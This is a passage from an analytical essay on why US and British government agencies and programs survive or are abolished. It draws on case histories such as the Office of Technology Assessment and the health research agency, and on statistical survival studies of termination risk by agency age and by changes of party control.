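
The Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of 1988 created two programs to help American industry, both run by the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Manufacturing Extension Partnership supports local centers that advise small manufacturers. The Advanced Technology Program shared the cost of risky research projects with companies. Neither regulated anyone, so comparing them can show which kinds of beneficiaries defend a program but cannot test the argument about concentrated costs.

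The extension program opened its first three centers in 1989 and had 44 by 1994, partly because it took over centers that the Defense Department had funded. After further growth and some consolidation, it had centers in every state, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership Program* (2021). Congress had meant the centers to support themselves with fees after six years and barred federal funding after that. The first centers would have reached the limit in 1995, and Congress repealed it in 1998.

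The technology program's appropriation grew faster, from $67.9 million in 1993 to $431 million in 1995 (Congressional Research Service, 2007). After Republicans won both chambers in November 1994, the new Congress took back $90 million of the 1995 money.

| Date | Program | Attack | Who defended it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Advanced Technology | House passes a bill with no money for it, 272 to 151 | President Clinton, with a veto | $221 million for 1996 |
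| 1995 | Manufacturing Extension | House Science Committee leaves its authorizing bill aside | Sherwood Boehlert, a Republican on the committee | House appropriators fund it |
| 1997 | Advanced Technology | House votes on moving its new grant money elsewhere and on closing it | Mary Good of the Commerce Department, who testified, and nearly all House Democrats | Both attempts fail, 163 to 261 and 177 to 235 |
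| 1999 | Advanced Technology | House passes a bill with no money for it, 217 to 210 | Supporters in the later budget negotiations | Survives |
| 2007 | Advanced Technology | President Bush requests no money | Congress writes a successor into law | Replaced |
| 2008 | Manufacturing Extension | President Bush proposes ending federal support | Congress | $110 million |
| 2017 to 2020 | Manufacturing Extension | President Trump proposes ending it in four budgets | Congress | $140 million to $150 million a year |

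Good's testimony is weak evidence of a constituency, because she was a Commerce Department official asking for her own department's budget. The 1997 House votes are more informative. The American Institute of Physics calculated that 79 percent of Republicans and 5 percent of Democrats voted to close the technology program. The program had some Republican support, but its survival depended mainly on which party controlled each part of the government. The House left the program out of its own bill every year from the 2000 budget onward, and each time the final law put money back (Schacht 2005, *The Advanced Technology Program*).

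The technology program paid large sums to relatively few companies, some of which already had lobbyists in Washington, so by Olson's reasoning it should have found defenders more easily. But each award was for a particular project, and a company had no further stake in the program once its project ended. The company probably also had tax or trade questions before Congress that were worth far more than one research grant. In 1996 the General Accounting Office, which audits programs for Congress, published a survey of the program's best-rated applicants from 1990 to 1993. According to the American Institute of Physics, the survey covered 89 winners and 34 companies that had narrowly missed getting an award.

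The extension centers are permanent organizations whose income depends on the program. In 2020 they employed just over 1,400 field staff, compared with about 55 federal employees, and worked with 9,741 manufacturers. States help pay for many of the centers. A legislator who votes to end the program therefore hears from an employer at home, and perhaps from the governor. When the Trump administration moved to dismantle the program in 2025, Senator Tammy Baldwin and 14 colleagues wrote to the commerce secretary on behalf of small manufacturers, according to *Trump Administration Moves to Gut Program That Helps Small Manufacturers* on the trade site Manufacturing.net.

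The comparison has weaknesses. The technology program was much larger in 1995 and closely tied to President Clinton, so Republicans had more reason to attack it. Many of them objected on principle to giving research money to profitable companies, while fewer people objected to advising small workshops. The technology program also lasted twelve years after the first attack, and it was a Democratic Congress that ended it. Congress replaced it with a smaller Technology Innovation Program, with $65.2 million for 2008 (Schacht 2008, *The Advanced Technology Program*). Large companies could not receive money from the new program, and Congress stopped funding that one too a few years later. Part of the explanation may be that Senator Ernest Hollings of South Carolina, who championed both the technology program and the extension program that Congress named for him, retired in January 2005.

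### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 for scientific advice independent of the executive branch. By 1995 it had 190 employees and a budget of about $22 million. Its founders tried to keep it neutral. A board with equal numbers from each party and each chamber oversaw it, and only the board and senior committee members could request a study. Its analysts had to set out several policy options without recommending one.

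This design left the office politically vulnerable, according to *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* (Leary, 1995). "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one," said John Gibbons, who had directed the office for 14 years. Ordinary members had little contact with the office. After the 1994 election, many of the chairmen who had used its reports lost their posts, and the new chairmen barely knew it.

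In February 1995, a Congressional Quarterly article said the Office of Technology Assessment had "no large, protective constituency, so it's an easy kill," a line repeated in the American Institute of Physics' *On the Edge* (1995). Amo Houghton, a New York Republican who sat on the office's board, testified for it that month. Connie Mack, the Republican senator in charge of Congress's own budget, wanted to abolish it and argued that other bodies could do its work. Robert Walker, who chaired the House Science Committee, complained that its reports came out too late. A full study took 18 months to two years, and Congress had sometimes already written the law by then.

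The office had supporters on the House floor. In June, Houghton proposed keeping it open within the Library of Congress with $15 million (American Institute of Physics, *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote*, 1995). The plan failed 213 to 214 after the Republican leaders closed the vote while two Democrats were reportedly still trying to take part. Democrats protested so loudly that the leaders held the vote again the next day, and the plan passed 220 to 204. In July the Senate rejected a similar proposal 54 to 45, even though two senior Republicans, Orrin Hatch and Ted Stevens, had sponsored it with four Democrats. House and Senate negotiators then agreed to end the funding, and the office closed on September 30.

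The office won quite a few votes from members who broke with their party, which is usually good evidence that an agency has defenders. But the defenders whom Leary and the American Institute of Physics name were nearly all legislators who had used its work or sat on its board, plus a former director. Scientists and academics praised the office, but few of them would have lost money when it closed. That left nobody to put political pressure on members who had no opinion about it. When the Senate voted, the American Institute of Physics' *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA* (1995) warned that a $15 million item in a $2.2 billion bill could easily disappear unless constituents spoke up.

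Two other facts may matter as much. The office belonged to Congress, so President Clinton was unlikely to veto a bill over it, as he had done for the technology program. Carpenter and Lewis also report that many Republicans thought the office had strayed beyond its original charter into subjects such as health care. The office's clients were committee leaders, and an election could remove many of them at once, even though ties to clients are supposed to strengthen with age. In 2001 Representative Rush Holt introduced a bill to bring the office back, which failed despite having 87 cosponsors.

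### The health research agency and the back surgeons

The Agency for Health Care Policy and Research was six years old when the same Congress targeted it. Doctors' groups, including the American Medical Association, had supported its creation. One of its main jobs was to publish treatment guidelines, and in 1993 it asked 23 experts to write one on low back pain. They found little evidence for surgery as a first treatment and advised doctors to start with other remedies.

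The finding threatened a small group with a lot of money at stake. According to Brownlee's *Newtered*, surgeons feared that Medicare would stop paying for some back operations and that private insurers would follow. A company that made screws for spinal surgery asked a court to block publication. The North American Spine Society, the surgeons' professional body, attacked the research as a waste of taxpayers' money. Neil Kahanovitz, a back surgeon in Virginia, founded a lobby, the Center for Patient Advocacy, and organized a letter-writing campaign. One of his patients worked for Henry Bonilla, a Republican on the House subcommittee that set the agency's budget, according to an extract from Gray and colleagues in The New Republic's *The North American Spine Society Has A Track Record*.

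This is close to the pattern Wilson and Olson describe. Patients who might avoid a useless operation stood to gain, but most did not know it and they were not organized. The surgeons had a society with a staff and a journal. The agency had existed for about five years before it acquired these opponents, because nobody had much reason to attack it until it published something that threatened a group's income.

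Professional groups could also change sides. In 1993 eye surgeons attacked an agency-funded study of cataract operations. They stopped when its data turned out to help them, and they used the data to discredit a government report on unnecessary cataract surgery and to get a consulting firm to withdraw a guideline that some insurers had cited when refusing to pay.

The back surgeons found allies who had other complaints about the agency. Its staff had estimated costs for President Clinton's failed health care plan, and the House Budget Committee accused the agency of taking sides. The committee listed the agency and the Office of Technology Assessment among 140 programs to eliminate. The agency's administrator, Clifton Gaus, defended it before Bonilla's subcommittee. In the summer of 1995 the House cut its budget roughly in half. Brownlee writes that the House voted to eliminate the funding,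 but The Gray Sheet's *AHCPR funding cut in half in House bill* and Ginieczki (2010), in *Are Appropriators Actually Authorizers in Sheep’s Clothing?*, describe a cut. Ginieczki, who handled the agency's relations with Congress for 14 years, adds that the attempt to remove all its money failed. Two senior House Republicans had already joined a Democrat in persuading their leaders to accept whatever figure the Senate chose.

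The Senate was friendlier, and the agency had well-placed people to speak for it. Three former members of Congress who had helped create the agency wrote the article that Daschle put on the record. Two were Republicans, and one, Willis Gradison, now ran the health insurers' trade association. Insurers could use research on which treatments were not worth paying for, so Gradison represented an industry that gained from the agency's work. In *The Future for The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality*, Frist recalls that when he was a newly elected Republican senator, his friend and former teacher, the Princeton economist Uwe Reinhardt, came to him for help.

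The agency received $125.3 million for 1996, a cut of about 21 percent. In June of that year a House subcommittee took away $19 million and restored it the same evening. AHCPR's *Media Advisory Regarding FY97 Funding* (1996) credits "broad-based support from the health care industry." The agency had an obvious interest in saying so, but a reversal within hours suggests that someone influential intervened. The reversal came seven years after the founding law and about a year after the attack began.

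The agency survived, but it stopped writing guidelines in 1996, after the House subcommittee urged it to reconsider them. In 1999 Congress renewed it with overwhelming support, removed "policy" from its name, and called it the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Under Greasley and Hanretty's rule, the original agency had ended. Its researchers and their grants continued, but patients lost the work that had threatened the surgeons.

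Retreat may have been a sensible choice. In *Does organizational adaptation really matter?*, Boin, Kofman and colleagues (2016) tracked mission changes at 142 independent federal agencies. Agencies that changed their mission before any legislative intervention were more likely to end, and the researchers judged it safest to respond to legislators. The health agency was not in their data because it belonged to a larger department, but it took this approach. Ginieczki describes how its leaders then cultivated the budget subcommittees by answering requests quickly and taking on subjects that members cared about. Members became protective of the agency and gave it new money for work on medical errors.

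Despite those ties, House Republicans tried to close the agency again between 2012 and 2015, as Roll Call's *Eliminating Health Agency May Take Financial Toll* (2015) reports. President Trump proposed eliminating it in his 2026 budget, but Congress refused. By then it had the kind of constituency that the Office of Technology Assessment lacked. In March 2026, more than 260 organizations, including hospitals, doctors' groups and insurers, signed a letter asking for $500 million for the agency.

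The administration went ahead without Congress. In April 2026, Carroll told a House subcommittee that the agency had awarded no new grants since April 2025, that about $80 million had expired unspent, and that fewer than 90 employees reportedly remained (*Testimony of Dr. Aaron Carroll, President and CEO, AcademyHealth*, 2026). Carroll represents researchers who depend on those grants, and his organization succeeded the group that lobbied for the agency's creation in the 1980s. After 37 years, the agency had defenders who could win a budget vote but could not make the administration spend the money.

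### Why two lasted longer than the others

Age alone did not produce defenders. The Office of Technology Assessment was the oldest of the four and the first to close. In 1995 it was 23 years old, while the health agency was six and the two trade-law programs were seven.

Outside organizations had a continuing stake in the two bodies that lasted longer. The extension program paid local centers, and the health agency paid university researchers and produced work that insurers could use. The Office of Technology Assessment had little money to hand out and served legislators, who could lose their posts. The technology program had plenty of money but gave companies one award at a time. An expert body seems to gain defenders fastest when it works somewhat like a benefit program, steadily providing money or services to existing organizations. This may also lead it to do what those organizations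 want.

The cases suggest only rough figures for how quickly defenders appear. The health agency had visible industry support seven years after its founding law, and the extension program had enough support after ten years to remove its funding limit. The Affordable Care Act faced its hardest test seven years after it passed, so these two bodies were not obviously slower than a large benefit program. But the Office of Technology Assessment never gained such defenders. The evidence on expert bodies better fits a risk that they never gain a constituency than a fixed delay before they do.

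Four hand-picked cases cannot settle the question. They are well known because they had dramatic endings or escapes, and all four came under attack from the same Congress. They also differed in size, ideology, the chance of a veto and the skill of individual allies, any of which could account for some of the outcomes. None of the four could fine a company or ban a product, so they provide little evidence about regulators, whose opponents would have more at stake from the start. A fairer test for expert bodies and grant programs would be to record which of all 140 programs on the House Budget Committee's list had paying partners or regular users before 1995, and then check which survived.

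## What survival studies show about the most dangerous years

The history of one agency can show who defended it, but not how often agencies end at that age. To measure this, researchers list the agencies founded over several decades, record when each one ended, and calculate the hazard rate, which is the share of surviving agencies that end at each age. If agencies become safer once they have defenders, the hazard rate should fall at some age, which would suggest how long the vulnerable period lasts.

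### Three predictions about age

Anthony Downs, in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), and Theodore Lowi, in *The End of Liberalism* (1979), extended Herbert Simon's account by arguing that an agency's ties to its clients grow stronger with time. Lowi wrote that "the longer agencies survive, the more likely they are to continue to survive." This implies that an agency is in most danger right after it opens and becomes safer every year.

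Theories of agency design give reason to expect that an agency will be safest at birth. Terry Moe, and separately Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast, argued in 1989 that politicians build protections into a new agency because they expect to lose power one day. Carpenter and Lewis point out that the coalition that created an agency is unlikely to break up within a two-year election cycle, so the agency should become more exposed later, as its founders leave office.

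Both ideas could be right, but at different points in an agency's life. The hazard rate would then start low while the founders are in power, rise as they leave, and fall as the agency finds new supporters. Carpenter and Lewis expected the same rise and fall, but because politicians need time to learn whether an agency is failing.

For the imaginary Dam Inspection Office, Downs and Lowi might predict a yearly risk of 8 percent in the first year, 5 percent in the fifth and 2 percent in the twentieth. For the same years, the design theorists might predict 2, 5 and 8 percent, and the combined account might imply 2, 8 and 2 percent.

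### Why Kaufman found so few deaths

Kaufman compared the federal agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973. About 15 percent of the 1923 agencies had ended by 1973, equivalent to a steady risk of about 0.3 percent a year. The share falls to about 6 percent, or 27 of 421, if agencies on both lists are counted, but most of the 421 were included because they still existed in 1973, so they could not have been counted as ended.

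Lewis reports that 62 percent of the agencies created from 1946 onward had ceased to exist by the end of 1997, although his own counts, 251 out of 426, come to 59 percent. His data contain 6,550 agency-years, one for each year that each agency existed. Dividing 251 by 6,550 gives an average termination risk of 3.8 percent a year, about twelve times the risk in Kaufman's group.

Much of the gap comes from the way Kaufman built his lists. Suppose the government founds 100 agencies in 1930, and 40 of them end by 1940 and another 10 by 1970. A researcher who looks only at 1923 and 1973 finds the 50 survivors and records no deaths, so the method misses the agencies that died young. Many agencies on the 1923 list had also already survived their early years. The US Geological Survey, for instance, dates from 1879.

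Kaufman also studied only agencies inside executive departments. Lewis cites work by Kenneth Meier suggesting that regulators inside departments have a friendlier environment than independent commissions do.

Agencies created before 1946 may have been more durable, since Congress created more of them by statute. Lewis warns against assuming much more than that, because people tend to remember the old agencies that still exist and not those that are gone, such as the Grain Futures Administration and the US Shipping Board.

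### A hump with an uncertain peak

Carpenter and Lewis tested the predictions about age most directly. They started from Lewis's data and removed two courts, the agencies meant to be temporary, and a handful of bodies that should not have been included. That left 398 agencies, of which 227 had ended by 1997. Their main models use 395 of the 398.

Leaving out temporary agencies makes sense for a study of political survival, but it removes many early terminations from the data. In Lewis's estimates, the hazard of termination for temporary agencies was roughly four times that for other agencies. A new agency whose founding law contains an expiry date therefore faces more risk in its early years than these results suggest.

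Carpenter and Lewis first plotted the hazard rate at each agency age and smoothed the curve. It began above zero, peaked at about five years, and then fell unevenly. It peaked again at 28 years, but few agencies in the data had lasted that long, so a small number of terminations could have produced the second peak.

Carpenter and Lewis then fitted mathematical curves while holding political and economic conditions constant. In one of these, the log-logistic curve, the hazard rises to a single peak and then falls if a parameter called sigma is below 1. Otherwise, it falls from the start. They estimated sigma at 0.74 with a standard error of 0.05, well below 1, so this curve had a peak. A more flexible curve also had one. Across these models, the peak came between five and twelve years.

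The wide range is less surprising once we see how the log-logistic curve works. It fixes the peak as a share of the agency's median lifetime, the age by which half of similar agencies would have ended:

age at peak = median lifetime × (1/sigma − 1)^sigma

With sigma at 0.74, the risk of termination peaks at about 46 percent of the median lifetime. That is five and a half years for agencies with a median lifetime of 12 years, and twelve years for those with a median of 26. In the same model, agencies created by statute have an expected lifetime about three times as long as those created by executive order, so their risk also peaks at about three times the age. The formula would produce this later peak even if both kinds of agency actually faced their greatest risk at the same age. Carpenter and Lewis also found that their fitted curves tended to overestimate the risk at young ages and underestimate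 it at older ones.

Their most informative test estimates the risk separately for each of the first 20 years, without assuming any curve, and compares it with the risk for agencies older than 20. The table shows some of the results. The odds ratio is the odds of ending in that year divided by the odds for a similar agency older than 20. The Wald statistic measures how clearly a year differs from year five. It has to exceed 3.84 to meet the usual 5 percent standard, or about 2.71 for a looser 10 percent standard.

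| Year of life | Coefficient | Odds ratio | Wald statistic against year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.05 | 0.95 | 2.71 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 2.03 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 1.92 | – |
| 9 | −0.25 | 0.78 | 4.66 |
| 12 | 0.60 | 1.82 | 0.40 |
| 14 | −1.68 | 0.19 | 6.00 |
| 19 | 0.72 | 2.05 | 0.08 |

Carpenter and Lewis find that the danger peaks in either year two or year five, but they cannot tell which. Year one looks about half as dangerous, which is their main evidence against Downs and Lowi, whose account requires the first year to be the worst. But the difference between year one and year five is only just significant at the 10 percent level, so agencies may well be safer in their first year, but we can't be confident of it.

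The evidence that the risk falls later is better but uneven. By the 5 percent standard, years 9, 10, 13, 14 and 16 are safer than year five, but years 12, 17, 18 and 19 are not. The estimate for year 19 is slightly higher than the one for year two. Each estimate rests on few deaths, since only 227 are spread over 50 years of agency age. Carpenter and Lewis also chose year five as the comparison because its risk was high, which makes it easier for the other years to look low.

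One survival study gives two different estimates of when agencies are most at risk. Its summary gives five years after creation, while its conclusion gives twelve, "according to our best estimate." Two years earlier, Lewis had used much the same data to examine how the risk changes as agencies age, and called the results inconclusive.

Some other data also point toward a hump. Carpenter's earlier reanalysis of part of Kaufman's data found that the hazard did not simply fall with age for agencies created between 1865 and 1923. *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis 2004) also cites Eric Newman's dissertation on the California state government between 1850 and 1975, which found a hazard that changed direction. Evidence from different periods and another level of government makes the hump less likely to be an accident of one data set, but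 it does not establish the year in which the hazard peaks.

### How hostile turnover changes the risk

In these results, an agency's age matters less than who holds power and how the agency was created. Carpenter and Lewis estimated these effects with a Cox model, a common method for measuring how much each factor multiplies the hazard without assuming how the hazard changes with age. A factor's hazard ratio is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of its coefficient. A ratio of 2 means twice the yearly risk, and a ratio of 0.5 means half.

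| Factor | Coefficient | Hazard ratio | Yearly risk if it would otherwise be 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Created by statute instead of executive order | −1.04 | 0.35 | 1.4% |
| Created by departmental order instead of executive order | −0.38 | 0.68 | 2.7% |
| President from a different party than the founding president | 0.48 | 1.62 | 6.5% |
| Same party holds the presidency and Congress | 0.50 | 1.65 | 6.6% |

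A change of party in the House of Representatives did not clearly raise the risk on its own. Its coefficient was −0.32, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The risk rose when the founders' opponents took the House along with everything else. Carpenter and Lewis measured that combination separately and found a coefficient of 1.10.

Suppose one party creates an agency while it controls the presidency and Congress, and the other party later wins both. Adding the coefficients for the opposing president, the opposing House and the full change of control gives 0.48 − 0.32 + 1.10 = 1.26, or an estimated hazard ratio of about 3.5 compared with the same agency while its founders were in charge. If the yearly risk of termination was 2 percent under the founders, it rises to about 7 percent. Over four years, the chance that the agency ends rises from 8 percent to 25 percent.

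Three out of four agencies would still survive those four years. But the estimate covers agencies of all kinds, including many that the new majority did not particularly want to close. An agency that its opponents had campaigned against would presumably be less likely to survive.

Lewis's earlier estimates are similar. An opposing president raised the hazard by about 67 percent, and single-party control roughly doubled it. He calculated that an agency facing a complete change of party control was about 20 percent less likely to survive ten years. The evidence is weaker for larger agencies. When Lewis limited the analysis to 247 agencies with known budgets, the estimated effect of complete turnover was smaller and not clearly different from zero.

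Democrats also closed agencies. Lewis notes that the Clinton administration oversaw the end of the Rural Development Administration and the Federal Grain Inspection Service, while the Republicans who took Congress in 1994 had different targets. But in the Cox model, the hazard of termination was nearly twice as high under Republican presidents.

Other causes of closure were unrelated to an agency's supporters. The hazard was about 2.6 times as high during wars, when presidents had more freedom to reorganize the government. It was lower when the budget deficit was large, even though politicians often present closures as a way to save money. Carpenter and Lewis explain that closing an agency costs money at first, and the government usually keeps paying for the work afterward. The deficit result is less secure than the others, because in the Cox model it largely disappeared once they accounted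 for how many new agencies the government had created that year.

The hump in risk around the fifth year remained after Carpenter and Lewis controlled for changes in party control, so turnover alone does not explain it. But they did not control separately for the start of a new administration, when Lewis had found the risk to be slightly higher. If presidents create many agencies in their first year, those agencies reach their fifth year as the next presidential term begins, and some of the extra risk around that age could come from the election calendar.

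### What structural protection adds

In his 2004 article, Lewis asked whether Congress can make an agency last longer by limiting the president's control over it. He recorded whether each agency was created by statute, whether its leaders had fixed terms, and whether a rule limited how many of them could belong to one party. He also recorded whether the agency was exempt from having its budget request reviewed by the president's budget office, and whether it was exempt from reorganization by a plan the president submitted to Congress, a power presidents had until the early 1980s.

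All five protections were associated with longer survival. Lewis estimated that an agency exempt from ordinary budget review had close to a 60 percent chance of surviving for 50 years, compared with 20 percent for others. Agencies with party-balance rules were more than twice as likely to last that long as those without them. The difference was smaller for fixed terms, at 35 percent compared with 25 percent, and that estimate was the least certain of the five. Exemption from reorganization plans appears to have an extremely strong effect, but Lewis advises caution because only one exempt agency in the data ended.

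Only the few agencies founded by 1947 could have reached age 50 in his data, so these figures depend heavily on the curve he fitted. His estimates for younger agencies are more useful here. A founding statute raised an agency's chance of surviving its first 15 years by 10 to 15 percentage points, and the gap grew to between 20 and 30 points by year 50.

Other things being equal, boards and commissions had about twice the hazard of agencies with a single head. Lewis suggests that their reputation for slowness makes them easier targets. But most agencies with fixed terms and party-balance rules are commissions, so the effects partly cancel out. Adding the coefficients for a commission (0.69), fixed terms (−0.46) and party balance (−0.77) and exponentiating the sum gives a hazard ratio of 0.58. A commission with both protections therefore had about 40 percent less yearly risk than a single-headed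 agency with neither.

Lewis argues that fixed terms and party-balance rules help an agency survive, even though neither makes it legally harder to close, because they stop each new president from moving its policy in a new direction. The agency's decisions then stay close to what the middle of Congress wants, so Congress has less reason to end it. If so, an agency could survive for a long time without organized defenders, because few legislators would want it gone. But Lewis had no measure of agencies' policies, so he assumed this link and did not test it.

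Regulators lasted longer than other agencies even after Lewis took these protections into account. He estimated that a regulator had a 48 percent chance of surviving 50 years, against 25 percent for other agencies, and that its yearly risk of termination was less than half as high. This counts against the argument that regulators are fragile because they start with organized enemies and gain supporters slowly. One possible explanation is that regulated companies prefer a regulator they know to an unfamiliar replacement. Another is that Congress weakens a regulator's rules without abolishing the agency, which would not count as a death.

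Lewis would have preferred to measure each agency's support among its clients but lacked the data, so he used the type of work an agency did as a stand-in for the politics around it. His data therefore don't distinguish a regulator with a strong industry ally from one with none.

All of Lewis's Cox estimates assume that a factor multiplies the risk of termination by the same amount at every age. His tests showed no clear sign that this was wrong, but such tests can miss moderate differences. We therefore don't know whether a statute protects a two-year-old agency more than it protects a 30-year-old one that has had time to gain defenders. The answer would be especially useful because a new agency has to rely on its legal protections until it gains others.

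### Programs change far more often than they die

In *After Enactment* (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed 2,059 federal domestic programs created from 1971 onward, instead of agencies. A program is a stream of spending, such as a grant for rural clinics, and one agency may run dozens of them. The people who receive the money probably care more about the program than about which office sends it, so program data are a better measure of whether their interests survived.

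In the first ten years, about 1 percent of programs died each year. Counting mutations as well, the yearly risk was 4 to 5 percent. Both rates fell after the first decade. The ten-year totals follow from multiplying the yearly chances of survival:

- death: 1 − 0.99^10 = about 10 percent
- death or mutation at 4 percent a year: 1 − 0.96^10 = about 34 percent
- death or mutation at 5 percent a year: 1 − 0.95^10 = about 40 percent

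So roughly nine in ten programs were still alive after ten years, and about six in ten had neither died nor mutated.

Berry, Burden and Howell also state that every program will have mutated or died within 20 years, but their own rates do not support this. Even if the risk stayed at 5 percent a year for all 20 years, 36 percent of programs would remain unchanged, and the true share should be higher because the risk falls after the first decade. For 99 percent of programs to have changed or died by year 20, the yearly risk would have to be about 21 percent. The statement may come from adding 5 percent twenty times to get 100 percent, which ignores that fewer programs are left each year to change or die.

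Carpenter and Lewis's data imply that an agency's average risk of being closed is 3.6 percent a year, which would end about 31 percent of agencies in ten years. That is much closer to the programs' combined rate for death and mutation than to their death rate. Carpenter and Lewis observe that the government often closes agencies but rarely gives up the commitments those agencies carried out. Many deaths in the agency data may therefore have left beneficiaries' payments intact, so groups that only wanted the money to continue had little reason to fight them.

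Berry, Burden and Howell also found that a program was in more danger when the party makeup of Congress had moved away from that of the Congress that created it. This agrees with Lewis's results on agencies, although a program can have loyal beneficiaries while the agency running it has none.

### British agencies and the minister's clock

A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can close an agency more easily than an American president can, because no separately elected branch can block the closure. If hostile turnover causes agencies to close, it should be especially dangerous to them in Britain.

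Greasley and Hanretty followed 723 British public bodies between 1985 and 2008 and recorded 420 deaths in 5,713 agency-years. The average risk was therefore about 7.4 percent a year, twice the American figure. Part of the difference arises because they counted renamings as deaths. Nearly half of their observations also come from advisory bodies, which often have few staff and no budget of their own, whereas the American data exclude advisory commissions.

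Half of the British bodies that ended did so by the age of ten, but this does not show that ten is an especially dangerous age. A constant risk of 7 percent a year would also end about half of all bodies within ten years. The records also cover only 23 years, so they miss bodies that lasted longer before ending.

Greasley and Hanretty found that a body was no more likely to be abolished when the government was ideologically far from the one that had created it. The estimated hazard ratio was 1.001, and the range of uncertainty excludes an increase in risk of more than about 12 percent for a typical difference in ideology. They suggest that parties may hold back because they expect the other side to retaliate later, or that agencies may adjust enough to satisfy a new government. The measure of ideology includes smaller shifts within each party's time in office, but Britain changed its governing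 party only once during those years, so the evidence on what happens when an opposing party takes power comes largely from Labour's win in 1997.

James, Petrovsky and colleagues (2016), in *The politics of agency death*, studied the executive agencies that carry out government services under a minister's department, which Greasley and Hanretty had excluded. Between 1989 and 2012, ministers tended to end agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially when those agencies attracted a lot of media attention. Missing performance targets did not raise an agency's risk of being ended. The replacement agencies performed no better than the ones they replaced, which makes it harder to argue that ministers were ending agencies because they had failed.

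These results are compatible with Greasley and Hanretty's. A minister may want to make a mark by replacing a predecessor's agency even when both belong to the same party. British ministers often change jobs after a couple of years, so the minister who created an executive agency may leave long before the governing party loses an election. James and colleagues also found that agencies relying less on the government's budget were somewhat safer. Those agencies may have had paying customers who wanted them to continue, or ministers may have had less to gain from closing them.

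Regulators are relatively safe in both countries. In Britain, a regulator's yearly risk of being closed was about half that of a body set up to represent consumers or other groups. Greasley and Hanretty argue that closing a regulator damages the government's reputation with investors, who want stable rules. If they are right, a regulator can have some protection from its first day, before any group has organized to defend it.

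A new regulator has limited protection, especially if it fails publicly. The British government created the Office of the National Lottery under a 1993 law to license and regulate the lottery. A parliamentary committee criticized its director, who resigned in early 1998 after a libel case between two bidders for the license. That April, the new Labour government announced that a commission would replace the office. The office was about five years old and had been through both a scandal and a change of governing party, so we cannot tell from this case which did more harm.

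Greasley and Hanretty found that public corporations, which earn most of their income from fees, had about seven times an advisory body's risk of termination in their first year, a similar risk by year five, and a lower risk for several years after that. The early risk was high because the government created some of these corporations only to sell them. Eastern Electricity, for example, lasted one year as a public company before the government privatized it as planned. Early termination can therefore be what an agency's founders intended.

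The effect of government debt also depended on an agency's age. Higher debt went with a higher risk of termination for agencies in roughly their third to seventh years, and with a lower risk for younger and older ones. Those years overlap with the early American peak, but the effect is too small to support the idea that they are especially dangerous. At its largest, around year five, a typical rise in debt increased the yearly risk by about 6 percent, for example from 7.4 to 7.8 percent.

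### One generation of agencies

Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010) studied agencies that the US government created during the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's response to the Depression of the 1930s. They found that an agency's original design affected its chances of survival, and that the effects of some design features changed as the agency aged. A legal protection may therefore not help an agency equally at every age.

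Studying one generation of agencies keeps the founding conditions similar, but it makes the effects of age hard to separate from the effects of historical events. Surviving New Deal agencies founded between 1933 and 1935 turned eight or nine during the Second World War. The Civilian Conservation Corps, which gave young men outdoor work, ended in 1942 at the age of nine. The Works Progress Administration, which employed people on public projects, ended in 1943 at the age of eight. By then, war production had created jobs for the people these agencies served. A chart of New Deal agency closures by age could therefore make eight and nine look like dangerous ages even if age had nothing to do with the closures.

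### Where the studies agree on age

In the American studies, the early years are more dangerous than the later decades. Carpenter and Lewis estimated that the risk in each year from the second to the eighth was about 1.25 to 2 times the risk after year 20. Berry, Burden and Howell found a higher risk in a program's first ten years than afterward. The two studies used different units and different definitions of death, which makes their agreement more convincing.

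Survival studies do not agree on which years are most dangerous. The agency data are consistent with a peak in risk anywhere from year two to year twelve, while the program data show a fairly steady risk through the first decade and then a decline. It is also uncertain whether the first year is unusually safe, because Carpenter and Lewis's evidence for this is borderline.

Neither British study shows whether agencies there become safer after ten years. Greasley and Hanretty used a Cox model and did not report the underlying risk at each age, and James and colleagues' main results concern ministers.

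Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll suggest that the vulnerable period ends after a little more than a decade, which fits the program data reasonably well. It fits the agency data less well, since the risk dips in years 9 and 10, returns in year 12, and is high again in years 17 to 19. For an agency's founders, the size of the effects may be more useful than the exact timing. Being five years old rather than more than 20 roughly doubled the odds of ending in a given year. A complete hostile turnover multiplied the hazard by about three and a half, and being founded by statute rather than executive order cut it by almost two thirds.

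## Whether falling risk with age shows that defenders have formed

Agencies and programs that have lasted for ten or twenty years are less likely to end than younger ones. This may be because they have gained defenders by then, but none of the survival studies recorded which groups supported which agency. The fall in risk has at least three other possible explanations.

If agencies gain defenders as they age, founders who shield a new agency for its first ten years should leave it much safer afterward. But if risk falls with age simply because fragile agencies end sooner than sturdy ones, that protection would only postpone a fragile agency's end.

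### Four explanations and how to tell them apart

| Explanation | Why older agencies end less often | What it predicts that the others do not |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders accumulate | Outside groups come to depend on the agency | Among agencies of the same age, design and record, those with more dependent groups are safer, and an agency that loses those groups becomes riskier again |
| Weak agencies die first | The fragile ones are already gone | No individual agency becomes safer, and the fall disappears if we compare only equally fragile agencies |
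| Politicians finish learning | A long record settles doubts about the agency | Closures follow visible failures, and the risk peaks earlier where an agency's results are easy to observe |
| The agency outlasts the first changes of power | Opponents have had their chance and moved on | The risk drops once a first hostile government has left office, whatever the agency's age |

All four explanations imply a lower risk at older ages, so a chart of risk by age cannot distinguish between them. Carpenter and Lewis favor the learning explanation, but they acknowledge that the same curve would appear if the founders' protection faded while new supporters gathered.

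Their models account for whether the founders' opponents held power in a given year, but not for how many hostile governments the agency had already survived, so they cannot test whether the first hostile government is the most dangerous.

### How a group's risk can fall when no agency becomes safer

Suppose a government founds 100 agencies. Fifty are fragile and face a 10 percent risk of ending every year, forever. The other 50 are sturdy and face a 1 percent risk every year, forever. The risk for the whole group is an average weighted by how many of each kind are left:

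group risk = fragile share × 10% + sturdy share × 1%

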